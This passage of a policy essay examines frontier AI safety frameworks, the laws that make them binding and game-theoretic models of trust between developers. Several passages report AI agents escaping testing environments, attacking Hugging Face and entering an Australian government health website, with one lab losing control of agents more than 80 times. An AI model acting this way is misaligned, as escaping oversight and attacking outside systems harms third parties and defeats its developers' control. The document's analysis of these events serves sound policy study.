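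Government requests do not explain the earliest framework very well. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered testing and security but did not include a document linking test results to decisions. The British government did ask leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, which may have encouraged OpenAI. But Anthropic had published its framework more than a month before the summit, using an idea from METR.

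Copying between companies explains this early stage better. If companies were copying each other, a framework would spread first to the originator's closest competitors, the documents would resemble each other, and companies with few ties to the group would adopt one late or never. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which was the next company to publish, and METR had tested models for both. The frameworks also share a basic design of thresholds, tests and safeguards, although, as Wildeford notes, companies seem to give it different names.

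The Frontier Model Forum probably influenced the content of frameworks more than their adoption. Microsoft founded it in July 2023 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the first three developers to publish frameworks, but did not publish its own until February 2025.

People also carry ideas between companies and governments. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another author who now works at the state agency that receives reports of AI incidents. These moves came long after most of the frameworks, so they show that ideas can travel this way but not that this caused the frameworks to spread.

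Copying can also have a legal motive. Wildeford explains that courts judging whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once several developers have published frameworks, a developer without one may have a weaker defence if its model causes harm. We would then expect large companies with a lot to lose in court to publish frameworks as soon as the practice becomes common. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fit that pattern, but all three also had a summit deadline that month, and nobody has shown that they were thinking about lawsuits.

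A company may instead publish a framework to shape regulation or to make it seem unnecessary. If so, frameworks should appear when strict laws look likely, and companies with little to fear from regulators should not publish them. But five companies published in February 2025, when the threat of American regulation was receding. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. President Trump had taken office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. The European Union was still drafting rules, which may have kept up some pressure, but Mistral, a French company directly exposed to those rules, was not among the five.

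There is much better evidence that developers want to shape regulation now that it is arriving. In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

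Anthropic's draft would also have required large developers to publish safety plans, and it would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft would make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today and could forestall stronger regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a competing bill in the House. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic's original framework was a lobbying tool, because a company can want regulation and also want the rules to resemble what it already does.

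Legal duty came too late to explain adoption. If it were the cause, every company above a law's size limit would publish by the date the law took effect, whatever its attitude to safety, and smaller companies might stay out. But all twelve companies had already published when the first American law took effect in January 2026. That law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the same revenue limit in a federal draft would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. None of them needed a law to start, but the law limits their freedom to stop. Without it, a company that published to satisfy a summit could have quietly withdrawn its framework once governments lost interest.

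### How publication became a legal duty

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he set up a working group to study how to govern the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The group's report proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government would check their claims. California adopted this approach in SB 53, the first American law to regulate frontier developers, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

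SB 53 requires companies to write, publish and follow a framework if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover topics including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. Companies must review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

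The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53, with the same revenue threshold. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved penalties ten times as high before the governor negotiated changes.

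Illinois's SB 315 also covers safety frameworks and incident reports. Its main addition, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, is an annual independent audit of each company's compliance, starting in 2028. In California, a company could break its framework without the attorney general finding out, so a regular audit may do more for compliance than a larger fine would.

The European Union combines a law with a voluntary code. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum revenue. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter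 must write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a European developer's competitors may never see its framework.

Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's largest penalty for a single violation is far smaller.

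Australia plans to go further than requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. On 10 November 2026, its government announced mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator to enforce them. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and respond to updated standards.

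The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. The government has not yet said which companies count as frontier developers, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would begin.

American state laws also face a political threat. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funding from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that an executive order cannot block states from legislating. Congress could override the state laws but has not done so.

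California's law now requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can still choose most of the framework's content.

### Federal bills and control over releases

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Besides the White House Accord, the administration has been working on voluntary standards for new releases since an executive order in June 2026. By late July, it had shown a draft to the leading developers but had not published it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

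The US government can still intervene case by case. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. It had placed the models under export controls, which it lifted around the end of the month. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the accord's flexibility but objects that it sets no limits on interventions like this one. A developer that keeps every promise in its framework cannot be sure the government won't interfere with its release. Rivals also learn little from such a suspension about whether the developer would have stopped voluntarily.

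Several bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with fixed duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies training frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license these reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

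The biggest dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. As introduced, the bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan has since been reworking it to override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

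The SAFE AI Act takes a similar approach but would leave states free to adopt stronger protections from the start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs said the aim was for safety never to depend "on a company's promise". The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, so the bill is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act.

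Senators have discussed a different kind of rule, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A framework's exact wording would then matter less, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail to take reasonable care.

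Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that compulsory frameworks have support in both parties, but that does not make a law imminent. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. Trump also opposes measures that he thinks would slow the industry. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so a united Democratic party would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

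### Suing over a broken safety promise

A government may not need an AI law to punish a broken safety promise, because consumer-protection laws already prohibit businesses from deceiving the public. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that fails to honour its commitments under the White House Accord, since the signatories made them publicly. Nobody has tested this theory against the accord, and a vague commitment would be a poor basis for a case.

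California is testing a related theory against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested models.

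The second claim depends on a difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. The complaint also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

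The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person the statements misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could hurt the company much more.

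If the state wins, companies will have to be careful about speeches and blog posts as well as frameworks. Rivals could then trust their public statements about safety slightly more. But the suit followed an attack that Hugging Face had made public. A broken promise that never caused a visible incident would be much harder to discover, let alone prove.

### Stronger promises or smaller ones

A company has more to lose by breaking the promises in its framework when the law requires it to keep them. In 2024, a company that ignored its framework risked criticism and perhaps losing some staff. A large company that does so in California now also risks penalties and an investigation into its internal records. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so a fine of that size would not deter it from breaking a promise if doing so protected a lead of several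 months. Lawsuits and the disclosures that come with them are probably a stronger deterrent.

The same duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose developer A promises to withhold a model until outside experts have spent 1,000 hours failing to get past its safeguards, while developer B promises only "appropriate" safeguards. Both release equally dangerous models after 600 hours of equally good testing. A has clearly broken its framework, and B probably hasn't. A's lawyers will want vaguer wording next time, although the original promise was much more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust A. Audits like those Illinois will require could strengthen this incentive, because an auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own framework will find more violations if the framework is precise.

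Companies have begun to separate legal documents from voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. OpenAI also keeps its explanation of how it meets Californian and European requirements separate from its Preparedness Framework. One reason is that each law requires particular information. But the separation also allows a company to put modest promises in the document that is clearly enforceable and more ambitious ones in the voluntary document. Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the voluntary document could still expose a company to legal action.

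Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to pause took effect in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did, but there is little evidence that the law caused it. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and the lack of industry-wide rules. In the same revision, it committed to regular public reports on risk, which a company trying mainly to reduce its legal exposure would have had good reason to avoid. SB 53 may have contributed, but the competitive pressure existed before the law.

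A similar problem affects reporting. A company that expects the government to use an honest incident report against it has a reason to interpret its reporting duties narrowly. Australia's government has agreed to explore "limited use" protections, which would restrict how authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement. These could encourage candour, but they would also reduce the consequences companies face for the failures they disclose.

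Minimum standards would more directly address the incentive to promise less, because a company could not escape them by weakening its own framework. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking the Senate to let government rather than companies set binding safety standards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He proposes letting the authorities block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

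California may act first. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes state recommendations for binding minimum standards, state-licensed evaluators with full access to companies, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Companies would have to prove they were complying, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and wants it in force before AI can take over most AI research, which he thinks could happen as early as the summer of 2027. But a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. Bringing it in sooner would require a two-thirds vote in both houses or a special legislative session.

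## The case that public commitments build trust

Companies still write most of their own safety promises, even where the law requires them to keep those promises, so competitors have to judge what a published framework reveals about the company behind it. People who expect frameworks to build trust think most developers would prefer to be careful if they could count on their rivals to do the same. If so, much of the problem is uncertainty about what rivals will do, and a company can reduce it by publishing its commitments and then keeping them.

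Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made this argument four years before Anthropic published the first framework. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They say careful development may be a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes on everything else.

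Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues that people can agree on if-then commitments without agreeing on how soon the dangers will arrive. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year will expect to need the safeguards then, while someone who thinks such a model is decades away will expect the commitment to require little more than some tests. He also hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to build good safeguards because they could release powerful models only with strong ones. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

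The theory of how distrustful rivals reassure each other comes from the study of war and peace. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007, first published 2005) argues that even states that strongly mistrust each other can cooperate, provided they are trustworthy. He thinks most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. On his account, reassurance helps trustworthy rivals recognise each other and should fail for untrustworthy ones.

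### When it pays to hold back

Suppose developers A and B each have a dangerous new model. Each developer can either hold, which means keeping to its safeguards and accepting the delay, or rush. The table shows the value of each outcome to A, using invented numbers.

| | B holds | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4 | 0 |
| **A rushes** | 3 | 2 |

A developer does best if it and its rival both show restraint, because neither loses ground and the public is safer. It does worst if it alone shows restraint. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other, and otherwise prefers to rush.

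Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. On average, holding is worth 4p + 0(1 − p), or 4p, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding is therefore better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, or p is greater than two-thirds. If A thinks B is 60% likely to hold, holding is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so A would rush even though it thinks B will probably hold.

Askell and colleagues use the same comparison, with letters instead of numbers, to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p, and the other four are changes to the payoffs. In this example, any one of these changes, if it is one point in size, lowers the trust that A needs from 67% to 50%.

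| Change in A's payoffs | A possible cause |
|---|---|
| Both holding is worth 5 instead of 4 | Joint safety research makes safeguards cheaper |
| Holding alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | Customers pay extra for the safer product |
| Rushing alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | Courts make a careless company pay for the damage it causes |
| Both rushing is worth 1 instead of 2 | A learns that an all-out race is more dangerous than it thought |

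Commitments therefore don't have to be enough on their own. If a framework raised A's trust in B to 60%, A would still rush in the original game but would hold after any one of these changes. The changes can also increase trust, because A has more reason to expect caution from B if caution is in B's interest. But if rushing alone were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and A would rush however much it trusted B's promises.

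Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading developers are close together, since a company can then gain more by cutting corners. They cite a pledge OpenAI made in 2018, with this danger in mind, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to building AI with general abilities before OpenAI did. Such a pledge would let a careful leader take its time without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it, but it would do nothing about a careless leader.

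### What a promise does to a rival's belief

Suppose developer A thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival B is sincere, and that sincere developers hold back while insincere ones rush. B then publishes a safety commitment. The fewer insincere developers would have published the same commitment, the more confident A should be that B is sincere.

Imagine 100 companies that look like B, of which 50 are sincere. If 80% of the sincere companies and 20% of the insincere ones would make the commitment, then 40 sincere and 10 insincere companies make it. A company that has committed is therefore 80% likely to be sincere (40 out of 50). That is above two-thirds, so A holds.

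Now suppose the commitment is easier to make, so that 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would make it. The 75 companies that commit include 45 sincere ones, so A's belief rises only to 60%. A trusts B more than it did before the commitment but still rushes. If every company would commit, A learns nothing from B's commitment, and its belief stays at 50%.

| Sincere companies that would commit | Insincere companies that would commit | A's belief if B commits | A's belief if B does not |
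|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Nobody declines |

If A initially sees a 50% chance that B is sincere, A needs a commitment that sincere companies are more than twice as likely to make as insincere ones. If A initially sees only a 20% chance, sincere companies must be more than eight times as likely to make it.

The last column shows what A learns if B publishes nothing. In the middle case, 25 companies decline to commit and only five of them are sincere. Publishing a mild framework may therefore raise trust in a company only a little, while refusing to publish one lowers it a lot. A competitor might reasonably trust the Seoul signatories that had published no framework by December 2025 less, although some may have had little to publish because they weren't building models near the frontier.

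A costly signal is an act that a sincere party will take more readily than an insincere one, which makes it evidence of sincerity. Expense alone does not make a signal useful, since an advertising campaign about safety costs honest and dishonest companies the same amount, and both may hope to win customers with it. A promise to let outsiders test every model before release is better evidence, because it requires little extra from a company that already plans to test thoroughly but forces one that plans to skip the tests to change its plans or risk exposure.

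If-then commitments are weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice, because a company can make one long before it has to act on it. Karnofsky values them partly because people who doubt the danger can accept them, expecting never to have to do much, but this also makes acceptance less informative. The choice a company makes between safeguards and speed when a model reaches a threshold is better evidence. A rival could learn more from Anthropic's Mythos delay than from the policy Anthropic published in 2023.

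The arithmetic so far also leaves out that a sincere B faces the same choice as A and will rush if it doubts A. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is sincere and thinks a sincere B is 80% likely to trust A enough to hold. The chance that B holds is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is slightly too low for A to hold. A's own published commitments can therefore influence A's choice, because A can rely on B to hold only if B trusts A. It helps if each knows that the other has understood its promises and believes them.

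### Small steps answered in kind

Rivals can build trust in small steps, so that a company that gets nothing back at any stage has lost only a little. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually, each responding to the other's openness. Developer A might tell B about a weakness in a common method of testing models. If B replies with a useful finding of its own, the two could exchange the results of attacks on each other's safeguards, and later admit the same outside inspectors.

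*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses a two-round game to set out Kydd's answer to how large the steps should be. Each of two states knows its own intentions but not the other's. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, and a hostile state gets the reverse. Either kind gets −1 if it cooperates alone and 0 if neither cooperates. The first round has the same payoffs on a different scale, and each state sees what the other did before choosing again.

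Suppose each state thinks the other is only 20% likely to be benign. Suppose also that other benign states cooperate in the first round, other hostile states refuse, and everyone treats cooperation in that round as proof of good intentions. The table gives the average total payoff over both rounds under these assumptions.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second round's | Benign state cooperates first / refuses | Hostile state cooperates first / refuses |
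|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

When the first round is small, a hostile state gains by pretending to be benign so that it can exploit the other side later, and cooperation therefore doesn't prove that a state is benign. When the first round is as important as the second, even a benign state is too afraid to cooperate. When it is half as important, the benign state cooperates and the hostile one does not, so each side learns which kind of state the other is.

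With these payoffs and 20% trust, the first round must be worth between 40% and about 67% of the second. With 10% trust, the range is 20% to 25%. Kydd claims that some suitable range always exists, however low the initial trust. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains why: reassurance can work if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A benign state fears exploitation as much as a hostile one does, but it gives up less by not exploiting the other side. Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Europe, often unmatched by the West, eventually persuaded suspicious Americans that Soviet aims had changed.

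An AI developer would have trouble sizing its steps this precisely. Sharing a safety paper probably sacrifices too little to prove much, and handing a rival the weights of an unreleased model would be reckless. Delaying a release by a month or admitting an inspector seems more useful. But the right size depends on how much a company stands to gain by rushing later, which its rivals have to guess.

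People also respond to reassurance less strongly than Kydd's theory predicts. When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, benign players recognised each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was far smaller than expected. Even after the most credible signals, players remained quite unsure of each other, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made reassurance substantially harder, whereas in Kydd's theory players can overcome low trust by starting with a smaller step.

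In *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans, people took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted its reassuring ones. The experiment did not test technology executives, who have more information and professional advisers. If executives react similarly, a company would need to keep several promises to make up for one that it appeared to break.

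Askell and colleagues warn that distrust can escalate. If developer A becomes more suspicious and prepares to rush, developer B has a reason to do the same, and A then concludes that it was right to be suspicious. They note that a degree of forgiveness can stop a mistake from starting this cycle too early. AI developers especially need it because a company can break a safety promise by accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a rival that treated the failure as bad faith might have loosened its own safeguards in response. But too much forgiveness is also risky, since a company that cut corners deliberately would also call the result an accident.

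### A shared vocabulary and an outside audience

Companies can also use frameworks to agree on definitions. Two executives may both promise to be careful with "dangerous" models but mean quite different things by the word. Karnofsky gives an example of a more exact threshold. It concerns a malicious person with a college education but no deep relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Two companies could still disagree about whether a model had crossed this threshold, but they would be using the same definition.

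Shared terms also help to prevent false accusations. If two companies disagree on what counts as keeping a promise, one may think it has complied while its rival thinks it has cheated and retaliates. Karnofsky points out that by 2024 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were referring to RAND's guidelines on protecting model weights, so a reader could compare their security aims on one scale. Their capability thresholds are still harder to compare because the companies use different baselines.

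A published standard also lets people other than rivals hold a company to its commitments. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can object more effectively if she can point to a specific promise than if she can only say she is worried. Karnofsky notes that two companies' policies involve the board or the wider staff in important decisions, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach. B might then trust A because it expects A's engineers to object, even if it doesn't trust A's chief executive. Wildeford expects a company that abandons its commitments to face public anger and possibly government action, but only if people are paying attention.

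Staff and customers can make a promise harder to break by acting on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, makes a related argument about states. Suppose two leaders say they intend to cooperate, and businesses under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If the changes are expensive enough, well-meaning leaders can reveal their true intentions simply by announcing them.

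Something similar could happen with an AI developer. Researchers might turn down other jobs because a company has promised to put safety first, and a bank might build its systems around a model because the developer has promised to control access to dangerous abilities. A company that broke these promises would hurt people it depends on. Preparation inside the company is also useful evidence that it intends to keep them. Anthropic has said that it had to hire many more people in security, red teaming and related work to have a reasonable chance of meeting its safety standard in time. Competitors can see some of this hiring in job advertisements and when their own employees leave to take the jobs.

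Customers are probably a weaker check than staff. As Askell and colleagues point out, ordinary buyers cannot judge the safety of aviation software and will find complex AI models just as hard to assess. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is a poor way to learn which ones could cause a catastrophe. Customers may also want the best model now, while the people most at risk from its misuse are not customers.

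### A model of voluntary commitments in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study whether voluntary commitments would survive among companies that copy whatever succeeds.

In the model, two developers race towards a large prize. In every round, each chooses to work safely or unsafely. A developer that works safely pays a cost and moves at a speed of 1, while one that works unsafely avoids the cost and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example. Developers that finish together share the prize. However, a developer that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

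At these speeds, if the probability of disaster is below one-third, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the risk. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any encouragement. Between these figures, they would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a commitment to each other before they race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer can follow any of five strategies.

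| Strategy | Makes the commitment? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely if the rival also commits, and punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | Works safely if the rival also commits, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Works unsafely |
| Safe outsider | No | Works safely regardless |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the developer that punishes it. In the model, 100 developers tend to copy those doing better than themselves and occasionally try something new. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy would dominate.

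Open risk-takers dominated when disaster was unlikely, and safe outsiders dominated when it was very likely. Enforcers dominated in much of the dilemma zone, partly because they worked safely only with rivals that had also committed, so an open risk-taker could not profit from their caution.

The paper's main argument for voluntary commitments is a comparison with blanket punishment, where developers could punish any unsafe behaviour, whether or not the rival had promised to avoid it. When blanket punishment hurt the rival a lot and the punisher little, it suppressed risk-taking even where the risks were worth taking. When it was inefficient, a lot of unsafe behaviour remained in the dilemma zone. Voluntary commitments improved both results because developers that openly declined to commit went unpunished, and those that did commit had a reason to keep their word.

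The results depend heavily on the sanctions. In the efficient case, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. In the inefficient case, the cheat slows by the same amount but the punisher stops completely. Cheats can then survive in the population, and more developers act unsafely in the dilemma zone. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, so that developers lost no speed by punishing others. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, it did less to promote safety in the dilemma zone.

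Real developers have no comparable punishment. A competitor cannot lawfully cut a rival's research speed by two-thirds because the rival skipped a test. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the public reputation of a developer that cheats, or using legal contracts, but a safety framework is not a contract between rivals. They also assume in their model that a developer learns of its rival's unsafe behaviour soon enough to punish it during the race.

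Older industries provide some evidence that voluntary schemes need a capable enforcer. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

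The model also understates the danger. In a disaster the developer loses its own gains, but the model leaves out the harm to everyone else. A risk of just under one-third counts as worth taking because only the developers' interests are included. If a disaster could mean a pandemic, the range in which open risk-taking benefits society would be much smaller, and letting companies decline to commit would look less attractive.

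### What must hold for commitments to work

The examples with two developers understate the difficulty. Suppose A has five rivals and suffers the full loss from holding alone if even one of them rushes. If A thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is below the two-thirds A needs, so A would rush even though it trusts each rival a great deal. A would hold only if it thought each rival was at least about 92% likely to do so. Commitments must therefore reach nearly every developer that could cause serious harm, including those with no interest in joining.

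Karnofsky accepts that this will get harder. Any given set of abilities becomes cheaper to produce over time, so more developers acquire it and they are less likely to all follow the same practices. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a developer outside the system came close to building more capable models. In 2024 he was less worried about the near future, because he expected the next generation of leading models to come from a small group of companies that had shown interest in such commitments.

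Rivals also need time to respond to each other. Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about cooperation when companies interact repeatedly than when they interact once, because a company that cheats risks retaliation later. They warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single interaction. A developer that expects an automated research system to put it permanently ahead has little reason to care whether its rivals trust it afterwards.

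Past behaviour would also become weaker evidence as the stakes grew. In the two-round game with 20% trust, early cooperation stops being reliable evidence if the first round is worth less than 40% of the second. A company that kept its promises when a month's delay cost it some sales might behave differently when the same delay could determine which company leads the industry. Rivals would need to make larger sacrifices as the technology became more valuable, because a record of small ones from 2024 would reassure them less each year.

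Finally, someone has to check that developers keep their commitments. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary commitments alone can keep the risks low, and expects their long-run success to depend on qualified outside auditors and regulation. In September 2024 he estimated that formal standards and outside audits would begin to develop within one to two years, and that policymakers could turn proven practices into law perhaps two years from then. California's law came a year after he wrote, ahead of the outside audits planned in Illinois and under the White House Accord.

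## The case that unchecked promises cannot build trust

Critics of safety frameworks think that even a sincere promise gives a rival little reason for trust until somebody outside the company can check it. The developer defines the danger, tests for it, decides what the results mean and can change the definition afterwards. It could use these powers well, but a rival wants to know what it will do when a dangerous model is ready and a competitor is close behind. If the framework permits both waiting and releasing, the rival has to guess, just as it did before the framework was published.

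### Two opposite decisions, both within the rules

The developer's first power is to choose what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that the company "currently" focuses on three areas of capability. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. If tests showed that a new model could talk most people into handing over their savings, the framework would allow OpenAI either to put persuasion back on the list and hold the model until it had safeguards, or to decide that the harm was still not severe or irreversible enough to qualify and release the model.

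Promises about testing leave developers similar discretion. xAI's framework includes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize". A release team could run a benchmark and hold the model because of a worrying score, or skip the benchmark and release the model, and it would comply with the policy either way. A firm duty to test would help, but the company would still decide how hard its testers try.

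The company also judges the results. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework's wording leaves management a lot of discretion. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "automating" them, although a model might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything.

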